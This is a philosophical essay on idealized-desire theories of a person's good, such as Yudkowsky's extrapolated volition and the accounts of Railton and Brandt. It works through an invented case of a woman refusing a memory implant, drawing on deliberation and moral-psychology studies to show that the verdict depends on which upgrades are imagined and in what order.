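# Whether an idealized self accepts or refuses enhancement depends on which cognitive upgrades are imagined, and in what order

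## What it means to ask what a wiser version of you would want

An enhancement is a change that raises a person's capacities above what health requires, such as a drug that sharpens attention in someone who already attends well enough, or a device that extends an ordinary memory. Some people refuse such changes, which raises the question of whether they would still refuse if they knew more, reasoned better or had a steadier temper. On one influential family of theories of value, the answer to such a question settles what is good for the person.

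In an invented case, a clinic offers Mara, a healthy forty-five-year-old with an ordinary memory, an implant that would let her recall nearly everything she reads or lives through. She refuses. She thinks the operation is riskier than it is. She also dreads remembering every old quarrel at its full intensity, and she suspects that she would no longer quite be herself if she forgot nothing. A friend who wants to help, and whose advice she will probably take, wonders whether Mara would still refuse if she were wiser.

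### Why look past the refusal at all

A story in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), shows why the friend might do more than take Mara at her word. The essay proposes a goal for a very powerful AI, but the story works without one. A man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, and the person he asks knows this.

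Handing Fred box A would give him what he asked for but would hardly help him. Yudkowsky explains the problem in several ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box. He would predictably look back and wish he had picked the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B. In Yudkowsky's vocabulary, Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. This distinction doesn't settle what the helper should do. Yudkowsky's options include advising Fred, opening both boxes, quietly moving the diamond, and letting Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

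Mara is turning something down, so a closer parallel is Sobel's pineapple example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Sobel imagines that he has no desire to try pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. This indifference does not show that eating it would do him no good. He argues that a desire formed with an accurate idea of the option has a better claim to authority because it responds to what the option would really be like.

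Sobel was answering a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, whose *Why Idealize?* (2005) compares consulting a person's desires to reading a watch. It makes sense to maintain a watch because there is a correct time, which a neglected watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, there would be nothing to fix. Enoch therefore asks why we should improve a person's desires before consulting them if those desires are what make things good for her. Sobel replies that someone who wants to find out which ice cream flavour a person likes best will have her cleanse her palate between samples and will vary their order. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows the right answer beforehand, because they give the taster a truer idea of what eating each flavour is like. This seems a good reply, but it justifies only giving Mara a better grasp of the implant,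 and being "wiser" usually involves more than understanding a choice better.

Fred's error is also unusually simple, because he has one fixed aim and a false belief about how to reach it. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives eight cases in which people appeal to an idealized self, and he thinks only one straightforwardly fits this pattern. In that case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that the puppy is a robot with no consciousness. In another, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she saw that it came from a wish to impress a friend. In a third, Ernesto is pinned by a boulder and can't bring himself to cut off his hand to save his life, though he would want himself to do it if he could step back and reflect dispassionately. Saying what Betty or Ernesto would "ideally" want requires siding with one part of the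 person against another.

Mara refuses partly because she overestimates the surgical risk. This is a box-A error, and correcting it is no more controversial than telling Fred about the diamond. Her other reasons, her dread of old quarrels and her sense of who she is, are not plainly errors.

### The four clauses

Yudkowsky explains "wiser" with a formula he calls poetic, which describes what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". He wrote it for humankind as a whole, and the rest of the formula is mostly about combining many people's wishes, which is unnecessary when the question is only about Mara.

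*Knew more* means having more facts, as when Fred learns where the diamond is or Mara learns the true complication rate. *Thought faster* means thinking further about the facts one already has. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, with another week to think, see and prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky then extends the phrase, by what he admits is an arbitrary declaration, to cover thinking *smarter*, with more computing power or more neurons. This is a large extension, because extra neurons, unlike an extra week, would make Mara a different thinker, and they are similar in kind to the implant she has just refused.

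*Were more the people we wished we were* concerns character. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of hatred. With less of it he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause's effect on Mara depends on whom she wishes to be, who might be less anxious or more content with the mind she has. *Had grown up farther together* adds the influence of other people. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". Decades of conversation, some of it with friends who have implants, could leave Mara with views she would never reach by herself.

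When a reader asked how anyone would carry this out, Yudkowsky described an idealized way to upgrade a mind: add new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what opinion they hold after fifty more years of growing up. An *imagined upgrade* is an improvement of this sort that we only imagine a person receiving, so that we can ask what they would then want. The *extrapolated self* is the person as they would be after a set of imagined upgrades.

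### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how trustworthy an extrapolated wish is. One measure, *spread*, is unpredictability. Spread is low if a person will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, and higher if there is a 30% chance they will want one, depending on things nobody can work out in advance. Another, *muddle*, is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it.

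*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It is short if they would readily agree on hearing the explanation, medium if they would need long education and argument before the point looked obvious in hindsight, and long if they find the wish completely incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision ground zero.

If correct risk figures alone would change Mara's mind, the distance is short, and a conversation with her friend is enough to cover it. If she would change her mind only after years of reading about memory and identity, the distance is medium. An extrapolated Mara who was far more intelligent might favour the implant for reasons nobody could explain to the real Mara, and that is a long-distance wish. Yudkowsky gives more weight to what such a remote self would forbid than to what it would urge, and he thinks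 people helping one another should hardly go beyond short distances. People are bad at predicting each other's considered wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", a friend should accept that. By this standard, Mara's friend may correct her figures and argue with her but should then accept her answer, even while wondering whether a wiser Mara would give the same one.

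### Older accounts of a person's good

Philosophers had proposed theories like this long before 2004. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under that test, the better of two options for a person is roughly the one she prefers when fully acquainted with both. Rosati (1995) calls the modern versions "Ideal Advisor" accounts because in each of them a better-placed self advises the actual one. The accounts differ on what makes the adviser better placed.

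In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tested desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant available information, repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. A desire that survives is rational. Velleman (1988) reports in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the available information comes from the science of the person's own day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt ruling out any influence from a person's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or "artificially induced feeling-states like relaxation". Under these rules, Mara may hear the surgical statistics as often as necessary, but nobody may calm her down first. If her dread of old quarrels outlasts every repetition, it counts as rational. Sennett thinks it is a serious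 mistake to count every surviving desire as rational, because an alcoholic's craving can pass the same test.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a far more generous upgrade. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about A's psychology, body, history and circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, because A+ has no use for more information but might still want A to get some. The same distinction matters for Mara. An extrapolated self with a superb memory has no use for an implant either, so her friend needs to know what that self would want for Mara.

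David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay first published in 1989, holds that values are exactly those things that people would tend to value under ideal conditions. The implant would therefore be a value only if people would tend to value it under those conditions. Lewis at first leaves open which conditions are ideal, then asks what they are. The one that Sobel and Enoch discuss under his name is full imaginative acquaintance, a vivid grasp of what having the thing would be like. The debate continues, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues against Railton's version. The discussion site LessWrong, on its reference page for extrapolated volition, lists Railton's theory among that idea's closest academic antecedents.

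### Many ways of being wiser

The lists do not match. Brandt forbids the calming that Yudkowsky's third clause would allow for anyone who wished to be calmer. Railton supplies all the facts, while Brandt supplies only the available ones. Yudkowsky's own list also changed. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the directions of improvement for a single person as knowledge, consideration of arguments, and a mixture of self-knowledge and self-control, and no longer includes growing up together. Murphy (1999) notices similar differences among the philosophers but asks readers not to let them obscure a remarkable consensus that a person's good depends on desires in some hypothetical situation. That is fair for the general form of the theory, but Mara's friend needs an answer about one implant, and the differences may change that answer.

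The *target enhancement* is the enhancement on offer, here the memory implant. The *verdict* is the extrapolated self's answer to whether the actual person should have it. A *route* is a full specification of which upgrades the friend imagines, how large each one is, and their order.

The phrase "if she were wiser" doesn't specify which upgrades to imagine or in what order. Suppose the friend considers four: more knowledge, quicker thought, better memory and better control of emotion. Using one or more of them, each at most once and in any order, gives 64 possible routes. If each upgrade can be modest or drastic, there are 632. Nearly all of these routes may lead to the same verdict, but someone would have to show that they do.

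*Dependence on kind* is a difference in verdict caused by imagining different upgrades. If the friend imagines Mara with accurate surgical figures and changes nothing else, one of her main reasons for refusing shrinks, and she might accept. If the friend instead leaves her beliefs alone and imagines her more at ease with herself, she no longer minds forgetting things but still believes the operation is dangerous, so she refuses. Both imagined Maras are wiser than the real one, in an ordinary sense of the word.

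*Dependence on order* is a difference in verdict caused by imagining the same upgrades in a different sequence. If Mara learns the facts while she is still anxious, she may fixate on the few patients who cannot shake off a painful memory and turn her refusal into a principle, which she then keeps once she is calm. If she becomes calm first, she may read the same reports evenly, give the bad cases their proper weight, and accept. This psychology is invented, and real minds may not work this way, but others have also worried about order. Sobel's ice-cream tester varies the order of the flavours to guard against a lingering taste. Railton suggests in a footnote that A+ could be reached through a series of small changes in belief, but grants that this works only if the order does not matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

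Spread, at least as the banana example defines it, is a different problem. Each of these imagined Maras could be perfectly predictable, with no spread, and they would still give opposite answers. The friend does not know which Mara to predict, so more accurate prediction would not help.

None of this would trouble the friend if all the routes led to the same verdict, which is called *convergence*. So it matters whether the routes converge when the question is enhancement, where the imagined upgrades may resemble the enhancement being offered. If they don't, it is unclear whether any one of the answers can still count as what Mara really wants.

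## How more knowledge, speed or memory could change the verdict

Mara refuses because of the surgical risk, the old quarrels and her sense of who she is. An imagined upgrade can change the verdict only by altering one of these reasons or giving her a new one. Extra knowledge, speed or memory could each do this, leading her either to accept or to refuse more firmly.

There is some evidence about all three from voters, citizens' panels and laboratory volunteers, though little of it concerns enhancement. It can show that knowledge, time or memory sometimes affects what people favour. Because these people all had ordinary human minds, it can't show how large the effect would be in a mind much better than any that exists now.

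### Facts about the implant

Suppose Mara thinks that one operation in fifty causes lasting harm, and the true figure is one in two thousand. If that risk was her deciding reason for refusing, she would accept once she knew the correct figure. But she might also learn that surgeons cannot remove the implant, or that the company that maintains it has twice gone bankrupt. Knowing all of this, she would refuse, although she would accept if she learned only the complication rate. Both versions of her know more than the real Mara does.

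The friend therefore has to decide how much knowledge to imagine. Railton avoids that decision by assuming full information, but the person he then imagines is very unlike Mara. Even a smaller upgrade may take a long education. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, this time a hunter-gatherer, what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching, and different possible Freds would probably finish with different answers. Yudkowsky doubts that Fred as he is now would recognize any of them. The science of memory is less foreign to Mara than programming is to this Fred, but years of studying it would change more in her than one belief about surgery.

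Some of the missing facts are about Mara herself. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart. A printout of this person's emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and reading it would change the person's mind. A similar printout might show that Mara's worry about identity is mostly fear of the operation, in which case the worry should fade once she has the right figures. If it instead showed that the worry is old, steady and independent of her other fears, she would have better grounds for refusing than she has now.

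### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists can't teach a whole electorate the relevant facts and rerun the election, so they have estimated the result instead. In *Uninformed Votes*, Bartels (1996) used surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He measured how political information was related to vote choice among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then assigned each voter the choice that a fully informed person with the same characteristics would probably have made.

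In simplified form, the model is:

*P* = Φ((1 − *k*)*u* + *kw*)

*P* is the probability that a person chooses a given option, and *k* is the person's level of information, from 0 to 1. *u* and *w* are the scores for the least informed and the fully informed people with the same characteristics. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a score into a probability. To estimate an informed choice, the researcher sets *k* to 1 and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a survey about memory implants gave *u* = −0.8 and *w* = 0.2 for healthy, middle-aged people with Mara's schooling. Someone at *k* = 0.3 would then have a 31% chance of accepting, and the informed estimate would be 58%.

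In the real elections, individuals' vote probabilities differed from the informed ones by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. As Bartels explained in *How smart is the American voter?*, actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the same idea to policy questions in the American surveys of 1988 and 1992. He concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because political knowledge is low and some groups have much less of it than others.

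This is close to what Mara's friend wants to do, since it starts from people like her and changes only what they know. But the surveys compared informed voters with other people, rather than following the same people as they learned. The informed voters may have sought out information because of interests or temperaments that also affected how they voted. Similarly, people who read about memory implants for pleasure probably have atypical attitudes to having one. "Fully informed" can also mean only that someone scored at the top of the survey's scale.

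The estimate also describes a group, so it doesn't show whether Mara would accept or refuse. A ten-point shift would change the more likely answer only for someone who started out nearly undecided. If Mara's chance of accepting rose from 10% to 20%, the friend should still expect her to refuse.

### Panels that learned about enhancement

Researchers can also teach people about a subject and ask for their opinions before and after. Quach, Barlevy and colleagues (2022), in *Framing Our Biological Futures*, report preliminary results from four American forums on human genome editing, with 150 participants in all. The organizers supplied a 22-page booklet and short videos, and the participants spent about six hours on the programme, much of it in small groups with a facilitator. They rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One said that it is acceptable to use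 genome editing for cognitive enhancement, such as intelligence. The average ratings for that statement were:

| Forum | Respondents | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 41 | 3.80 | 2.54 | −1.26 |
| Waco | 31 | 3.61 | 2.65 | −0.96 |
| Phoenix | 51 | 3.55 | 2.76 | −0.79 |
| Online | 24 | 4.67 | 4.71 | +0.04 |

Support at the in-person forums fell by about one point, from slightly below the midpoint of 4. Online support hardly changed, though online support for enhancing strength or vision rose from 4.71 to 5.14. The organizers had recruited the online group in mainly conservative areas, and it met over two days instead of one. Either difference might explain the contrast, but so might chance, because the group was so small.

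The fall in support is the closest thing here to evidence that learning can turn people against cognitive enhancement, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from learning facts. Participants at each table also discussed one of four imagined futures for 2040, which the designers had exaggerated to provoke debate, and they heard one another's opinions all day. Participants worried that only the rich would benefit, that the changes were irreversible, and that future people would have no say in them. Mara is deciding for herself, so the last worry hardly applies to her. Inequality might trouble her, though, so learning about the implant could remove her old reason for refusing and give her a new one.

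Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues (2022), in *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, came closer to separating the effects of facts from those of discussion. South African applicants had to answer every question correctly on a test of background material to take part. The 29 participants voted a week before three evenings of discussion on Zoom, at the end of each evening, and again a week later. Every proposal included the condition that editing was safe and effective. Between the first and last votes, support for letting parents prevent a serious heritable disease, with no further conditions, rose from 65% to 93%. Support did not change significantly for any of the enhancement proposals, one of which covered talents such as intelligence and athletic ability, and clear majorities still opposed them.

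The participants had learned the basic facts before they first voted, so the study mainly measured the effect of discussing them. Discussion changed opinion about disease but had no detectable effect on opinion about enhancement, although only a large shift would be detectable among 29 people. The safety condition also matters for Mara because it removes, at least on paper, her most clearly mistaken reason, and most participants were still opposed under that condition.

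Their discussion of intelligence suggests why. Some argued that it was a special case because cleverer people would benefit everyone else. Others replied that editing could start the evolution of a new kind of human who might find it hard to identify with unedited people. This worry resembles Mara's fear of no longer being herself, but for the species as a whole, and knowing the correct risk figures would not resolve it.

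People can also learn the same things and still disagree. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) covers 21 patients and relatives affected by genetic conditions, who spent four days questioning experts and deliberating. They considered serious disease, an easier case than enhancement. All agreed that the UK government should consider debating a change in the law, but their views were still spread across a scale from 0 to 10.

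Most of the 23 jurors who met in Australia in June 2021 wanted to limit human genome editing to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing childhood deaths. "Improving quality of life" could include or exclude Mara's implant. In *Genome editing*, Nicol, Rudge and colleagues found the same wide range of outlooks among the jurors, a control group, the general population and experts. If knowledge were enough to settle the matter, the experts should have agreed with one another more than the other groups did.

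### Knowing what the enhanced life is like

Mara could pass any test about the implant and still have little idea what it is like to live with one. Sobel's pineapple example and Lewis's condition of full imaginative acquaintance both concern knowledge of what an experience is like. This knowledge bears most directly on her dread of remembering old quarrels, which is partly a prediction about how it would feel. She might find a quarrel bearable when she also remembers the apology that followed, or she might find it worse than she feared. She might also discover something she had left out, such as the pleasure of recalling a whole afternoon with a grandmother who died years ago.

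The result would depend on which experiences the friend included. Mara would probably like the implant better if she sampled the afternoon with her grandmother than if she sampled the worst month of her marriage. Sobel's ice-cream taster can have another spoonful of each flavour, but perfect recall lasts for decades, and some of its effects might take years to appear. Mara could not learn from an hour of it whether her grudges would still fade.

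The panels offered little acquaintance of this kind. Wellcome Connecting Science's jurors had first-hand experience of genetic disease, but not of life after editing, and they still disagreed. Quach and colleagues gave participants first-person stories about six invented characters, including a Deaf author and a driver with an undiagnosed illness, and asked people with similar lives to check the stories. Nobody has lived with Mara's implant, so nobody could check a story about it from experience. It is also unclear whether she could become acquainted with that life without having the implant.

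### More time, and better reasoning

Yudkowsky puts both more time and better reasoning under "thought faster", but they could affect Mara differently. A person who thinks ten times as fast for a week does ten weeks of thinking, if she doesn't tire. Only better reasoning would let Mara follow arguments that her present self could not follow in any amount of time.

With more time, Mara might notice that she has kept diaries and photographs for thirty years without feeling that they made her someone else. She would then worry less about her identity. Arbital gives a similar case, in which someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family could give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. But more time could also weaken the case for the implant. In Yudkowsky's banana example, the extra week goes into finding a simpler way to the same end. Mara might likewise realize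 that a searchable diary would give her most of what she wants from perfect recall without surgery, in which case she would still refuse the implant, but for a better reason.

Most experiments on time and moral judgment use dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a siding, where it will kill one. According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, a fast emotional process tends to make people oppose such killings, while a slow, effortful one tends to make them favour saving the larger number, which psychologists call the utilitarian answer. If the theory is right, people with more time should give the utilitarian answer more often.

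Some findings fit the theory. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* cites evidence that people judge differently when they have seconds to answer instead of minutes. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2008) put people under extra mental load while they considered dilemmas. The load interfered specifically with utilitarian judgments. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, the load slowed these judgments, and similar disruption in some later experiments made people less likely to make them at all. That paper also lists contrary results.

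Bago and De Neys (2019) tested the effect of time more directly by having each person answer twice, first at once and then after careful thought. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, report results from a two-response experiment of this design. In about 74% of cases, people gave the utilitarian answer both times. In about 11% they switched to it on reflection, in 10% they opposed the killing both times, and in the remaining 5% or so they switched away from the utilitarian answer. Extra time changed about one answer in six, and most people who ended with the utilitarian answer had given it at once.

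Quinlan and Cohen also object to how researchers in this field interpret the answers. Researchers treat pulling the lever as a product of slow utilitarian reasoning, but someone could pull it at random, by mistake or for another reason. Quinlan and Cohen describe a reanalysis of an early study in which people had seemed especially slow to approve of killing someone with their own hands. The effect came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved, and the predicted pattern disappeared without them. The objection is fair, and it means Mara's friend can't assume she knows how time to think would change her answer. The experiments also involve only seconds or minutes of thought, while even Yudkowsky's banana example allows an extra week.

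Better reasoning should help Mara spot contradictions among her beliefs, but it could also help her defend a conclusion she has already reached. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested something similar by asking Americans to interpret a small table of numbers. People who were good with numbers read the table correctly more often than others when it was about a skin cream, but they were the most divided along political lines when it was about gun control. Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, so skill may not generally make people more partisan. If it did for Mara, a cleverer Mara might build an elaborate theory of personal identity to defend a refusal that the real Mara would have dropped after a good conversation.

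The phrase "thought faster" also doesn't specify which kinds of thinking speed up. Yudkowsky refers to "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes", and worrying is an existing cognitive process. If everything in Mara's head runs ten times as fast, she can do ten days' worth of worrying in one day. Someone who wants her to think more without worrying more has to add emotional control, which is a different upgrade. The friend must also choose when to ask for the verdict. Mara might lean towards the implant after a month of thought and against it after a year, and specifying that she thinks faster doesn't settle which of those times to choose.

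### Holding more in mind at once

"Better memory" can mean better working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, or better recall of the past. Yudkowsky doesn't list memory as a separate improvement, though the extra neurons he imagines could supply either kind.

Working memory matters because Mara has several reasons to weigh and may lose track of some while considering others. Suppose, artificially, that she could put numbers on them. Better recall at work counts +3, remembering her family's stories +3, reliving quarrels −4, and the threat to her sense of self −1. If she can hold only the work benefit and the quarrels in mind, the total is −1 and she refuses. If she can hold all four in mind, the total is +1 and she accepts. A still larger working memory might let her also consider a fifth reason, that her friends would dislike talking to someone who forgets nothing, which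 counts −2. The total is then −1 and she refuses again. A modest upgrade changes her answer and a larger one changes it back, even though the weight of each reason stays the same.

Some evidence connects working memory with moral judgment. In *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) asked people how appropriate it would be to kill one person to save others in 24 dilemmas. The dilemmas varied in how physically direct the killing was, whether the person judging was in danger, whether the victim would die anyway, and whether the death was intended, and all four factors affected the judgments. People who scored higher on working memory tests found certain types of killing more appropriate, and their judgments were more consistent.

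The study compared different people, however, and nobody's working memory improved during it. People with large working memories may also differ from others in schooling or temperament, which could explain some of the result. Greene and colleagues provide better evidence of cause because they imposed an extra mental load, but this used up people's capacity rather than adding to it. A person who reasons worse when distracted won't necessarily reach a new conclusion with twice the usual capacity.

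The finding about consistency may be more useful to Mara's friend than the one about killing. If Mara's answer now depends on which reason she thought of last, a larger working memory might make it more consistent. That route would then give the friend a more reliable verdict, whether Mara accepted or refused. But if Mara were wrong about the surgical risk, she would still refuse for a bad reason, even if her answer were consistent.

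### Remembering one's own past

Moore, Clark and Kane tested only working memory, so their results give no evidence about better recall of one's own life, which Mara's implant would provide. Better recall could affect all three of her reasons. She might remember that she dreaded her eye operation for months but was glad of it within a week, and so give less weight to her present fear of surgery. She might recall the quarrels more accurately and find that most were short and ended well. She might also see how much she has already changed over forty-five years while remaining, as far as she can tell, herself.

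Accurate recall could just as well support her refusal. Perhaps the quarrels were worse than she now believes, and forgetting allowed her to forgive. She might also remember earlier purchases that promised to change her life but went unused. What she would remember depends on what actually happened, so the friend cannot work out the verdict from the idea of better recall alone. He would have to know a good deal about Mara's life, including things she has forgotten.

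He would also have to say what kind of recall he means, because different improvements in memory could lead Mara to different verdicts. If she could look up any quarrel when she chose to and learn what everyone said without feeling it again, she could easily accept the implant afterwards. If the quarrels returned uninvited, with all the anger they had at the time, the imagined upgrade would itself be what she dreads about the implant, and she could easily refuse.

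## How emotional regulation and a chosen character could change the verdict

How much Mara would mind remembering a quarrel depends on how she would feel while remembering it. The friend can imagine changing her feelings as well as her memory. He could picture her less afraid of surgery, less upset by old arguments, or less attached to the person she is now. Knowledge, speed and memory help Mara weigh her reasons. Changing her feelings can make a reason matter more or less to her, or remove it altogether, without her learning or working out anything new.

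### Does the feeling distort the refusal or make it up?

Suppose picturing the operating theatre frightens Mara so much that she can't take in that only one operation in two thousand causes lasting harm. On the *distortion* reading, feelings like this push her answer away from what she cares about. Calming her before asking is then as harmless as waiting for someone to sober up.

On the *content* reading, Mara's refusal consists of her feelings. She is attached to being someone who lets things go, and refusing an implant that would give her perfect recall is part of that attachment. If the friend imagines her without it, the imagined Mara will probably accept the implant, but this doesn't show that the attachment was a mistake. A father who lost all feeling for his children might happily take a job on another continent, but we wouldn't conclude that he had really wanted to go all along.

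Both readings can be true of the same person. Mackenzie (2010) explains in *Emotions reflection and moral agency* that Aristotle and Hume thought emotions alert people to what matters but can also mislead them. Hume's remedy was to correct emotions by reflection, much as people learn to allow for illusions of the senses. He thought people see moral matters correctly through the "calm" passions that result. A Mara who was calm in Hume's sense could still have her attachments.

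Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* separates a strong hypothesis, that emotion constitutes moral judgment, from a weak one, that emotion only influences it. Psychologists have not often drawn this distinction. An experiment in which a judgment changes with a feeling fits both hypotheses, so it can't show whether calming Mara would correct her refusal or remove it.

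One rough test is whether Mara's feeling changes when her beliefs do. If her fear fades once she learns the true risk, she only needed more knowledge. If it stays just as strong when she sincerely agrees that the risk is tiny, it looks like a distortion. But statistics wouldn't change her attachment to forgetting or her love for her sister either. The test works for fear because fear usually comes with a belief about danger, while an attachment need not come with any belief that could turn out to be false.

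*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes an experiment that suggests another test. Pastötter and colleagues found that negative emotion made people more likely to say no both when asked whether harming one person to save many was permissible and when asked whether *not* harming that person was permissible. When Mara is anxious, the friend could ask her one week whether she is willing to have the implant, and another week whether she is willing to give up the chance of it for good. If she says no both times, her anxiety makes her more likely to say no in general and has little to do with the implant. If she is attached to forgetting, she should refuse the implant and be willing to give it up.

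Brandt's ban on relaxing a person beforehand would protect an attachment like this, but it would also leave Mara's heart pounding.

### Dampening, reappraisal and control

"Emotional control" could mean several things. One is *dampening*, which weakens a feeling without changing the person's beliefs. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, defends it against the philosopher John Harris, who would rather correct the false beliefs behind a bad feeling. Douglas replies that painkillers reduce pain without removing its cause, and that therapists can treat a fear of spiders by exposing patients to increasingly spider-like things, even if the patients still believe spiders are poisonous. His main example is James, a judge who knows that a racist upbringing still biases his sentencing and who could take a drug to weaken the bias. James's case is easy because he already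 disowns the feeling, whereas Mara disowns her terror of operating theatres but not her wish to forget.

The effect of dampening depends on which feelings it weakens. In the earlier example, Mara's five reasons added up to −1, so she refused. A drug that weakened all five by 40% would bring the total to −0.6, and she would still refuse. But the benefit at work, worth +3, may be an unemotional calculation about her career, which the drug would not affect. If only the other four reasons, which add up to −4, shrink by 40%, the total is +0.6 and she accepts.

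*Reappraisal* means changing how you feel about something by thinking about it differently. Mara might come to see an old quarrel with her husband as a sign of how much they both cared about the marriage. Ochsner (2007) points out in *How Thinking Controls Feeling* that this ability has less flattering names, including "rationalization" and "spin". Mara could equally see the quarrel as the first of a hundred like it, and both descriptions might be true. So the friend would have to choose a reappraisal for her, and his choice could decide the verdict.

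*Control over when to feel* keeps every feeling available at full strength. Douglas's everyday examples include a serial philanderer who avoids places that tempt him, and a person who sets a television to flash pictures of poverty, too briefly to notice, in order to feel more sympathy for the poor. Control can turn a feeling up as well as down. A Mara who had it could look back on any quarrel without feeling the anger, and she would have little left to dread. But the real Mara would get the implant without the control, and the extrapolated self has to allow for that if she is answering Railton's question about what to want for the actual person.

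### Two experiments that moved judgment in different directions

Researchers have tested in the laboratory how changing people's feelings affects their moral judgments, though not their judgments about enhancement. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2012) ran three studies of reappraisal using dilemmas about disgusting behaviour, which people usually condemn intuitively. In the first study, people with a stronger habit of reappraising their emotions made fewer intuitive judgments. In the second, people described their reasoning in their own words, and those who reappraised more also deliberated longer and made fewer intuitive judgments. In the third, everyone watched an emotional film, and the researchers told some of them to reappraise their reactions as they watched. This group later reported weaker emotional reactions to the dilemmas, which led to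 fewer intuitive judgments.

Only the film study is good evidence that reappraisal changes judgment, since the others compared people who may have differed in many ways. Even in the film study, the instruction may have made people think harder as well as feel less. If so, a friend who imagines Mara reappraising her fears is also imagining her doing some of the extra thinking that was supposed to be a separate upgrade. A less intuitive judgment also isn't necessarily a better one.

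Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, used citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the brain chemical serotonin. The study had 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. At different times, each took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Some dilemmas were impersonal, like pulling a lever to divert the runaway train. Others were more like pushing a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the train.

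On citalopram, people were more likely to judge a harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. Almost all of this effect came from volunteers who scored high on empathy. The volunteers also played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. On citalopram they rejected fewer unfair offers. Siegel and Crockett report that neither mood nor a changed opinion of the offers' fairness could explain this. The volunteers apparently found the offers just as unfair but were less willing to make the other player lose money, so the drug seems to have changed what they cared about without correcting any belief.

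Reappraisal moved people away from their first emotional response, disgust, while citalopram moved them further towards a different one, an aversion to causing harm. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but a friend who pictures Mara "on something to take the edge off" can't assume she would become less cautious.

Calming the body doesn't reliably have the same effect as reappraisal either. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) gave some volunteers 40 mg of propranolol and others a placebo. The drug lowered heart rate without changing the mood people reported, and it made them less willing to accept harming one person to save several. If a racing heart stopped people from pushing the man, slowing it should have made them more willing. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement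 of harm* (Martinez, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern again. Mara's friend might therefore get different answers by asking what a calmer Mara would choose and what she would judge to be right.

The verdict also depends on which emotion changes. Siegel and Crockett cite an experiment by Ugazio and colleagues in which disgust made people less willing to endorse harmful acts and anger made them more willing. Mara might be frightened of the implant and furious with herself for forgetting her sister's birthday. Less fear would make her more likely to accept the implant, and less anger would make her more likely to refuse it.

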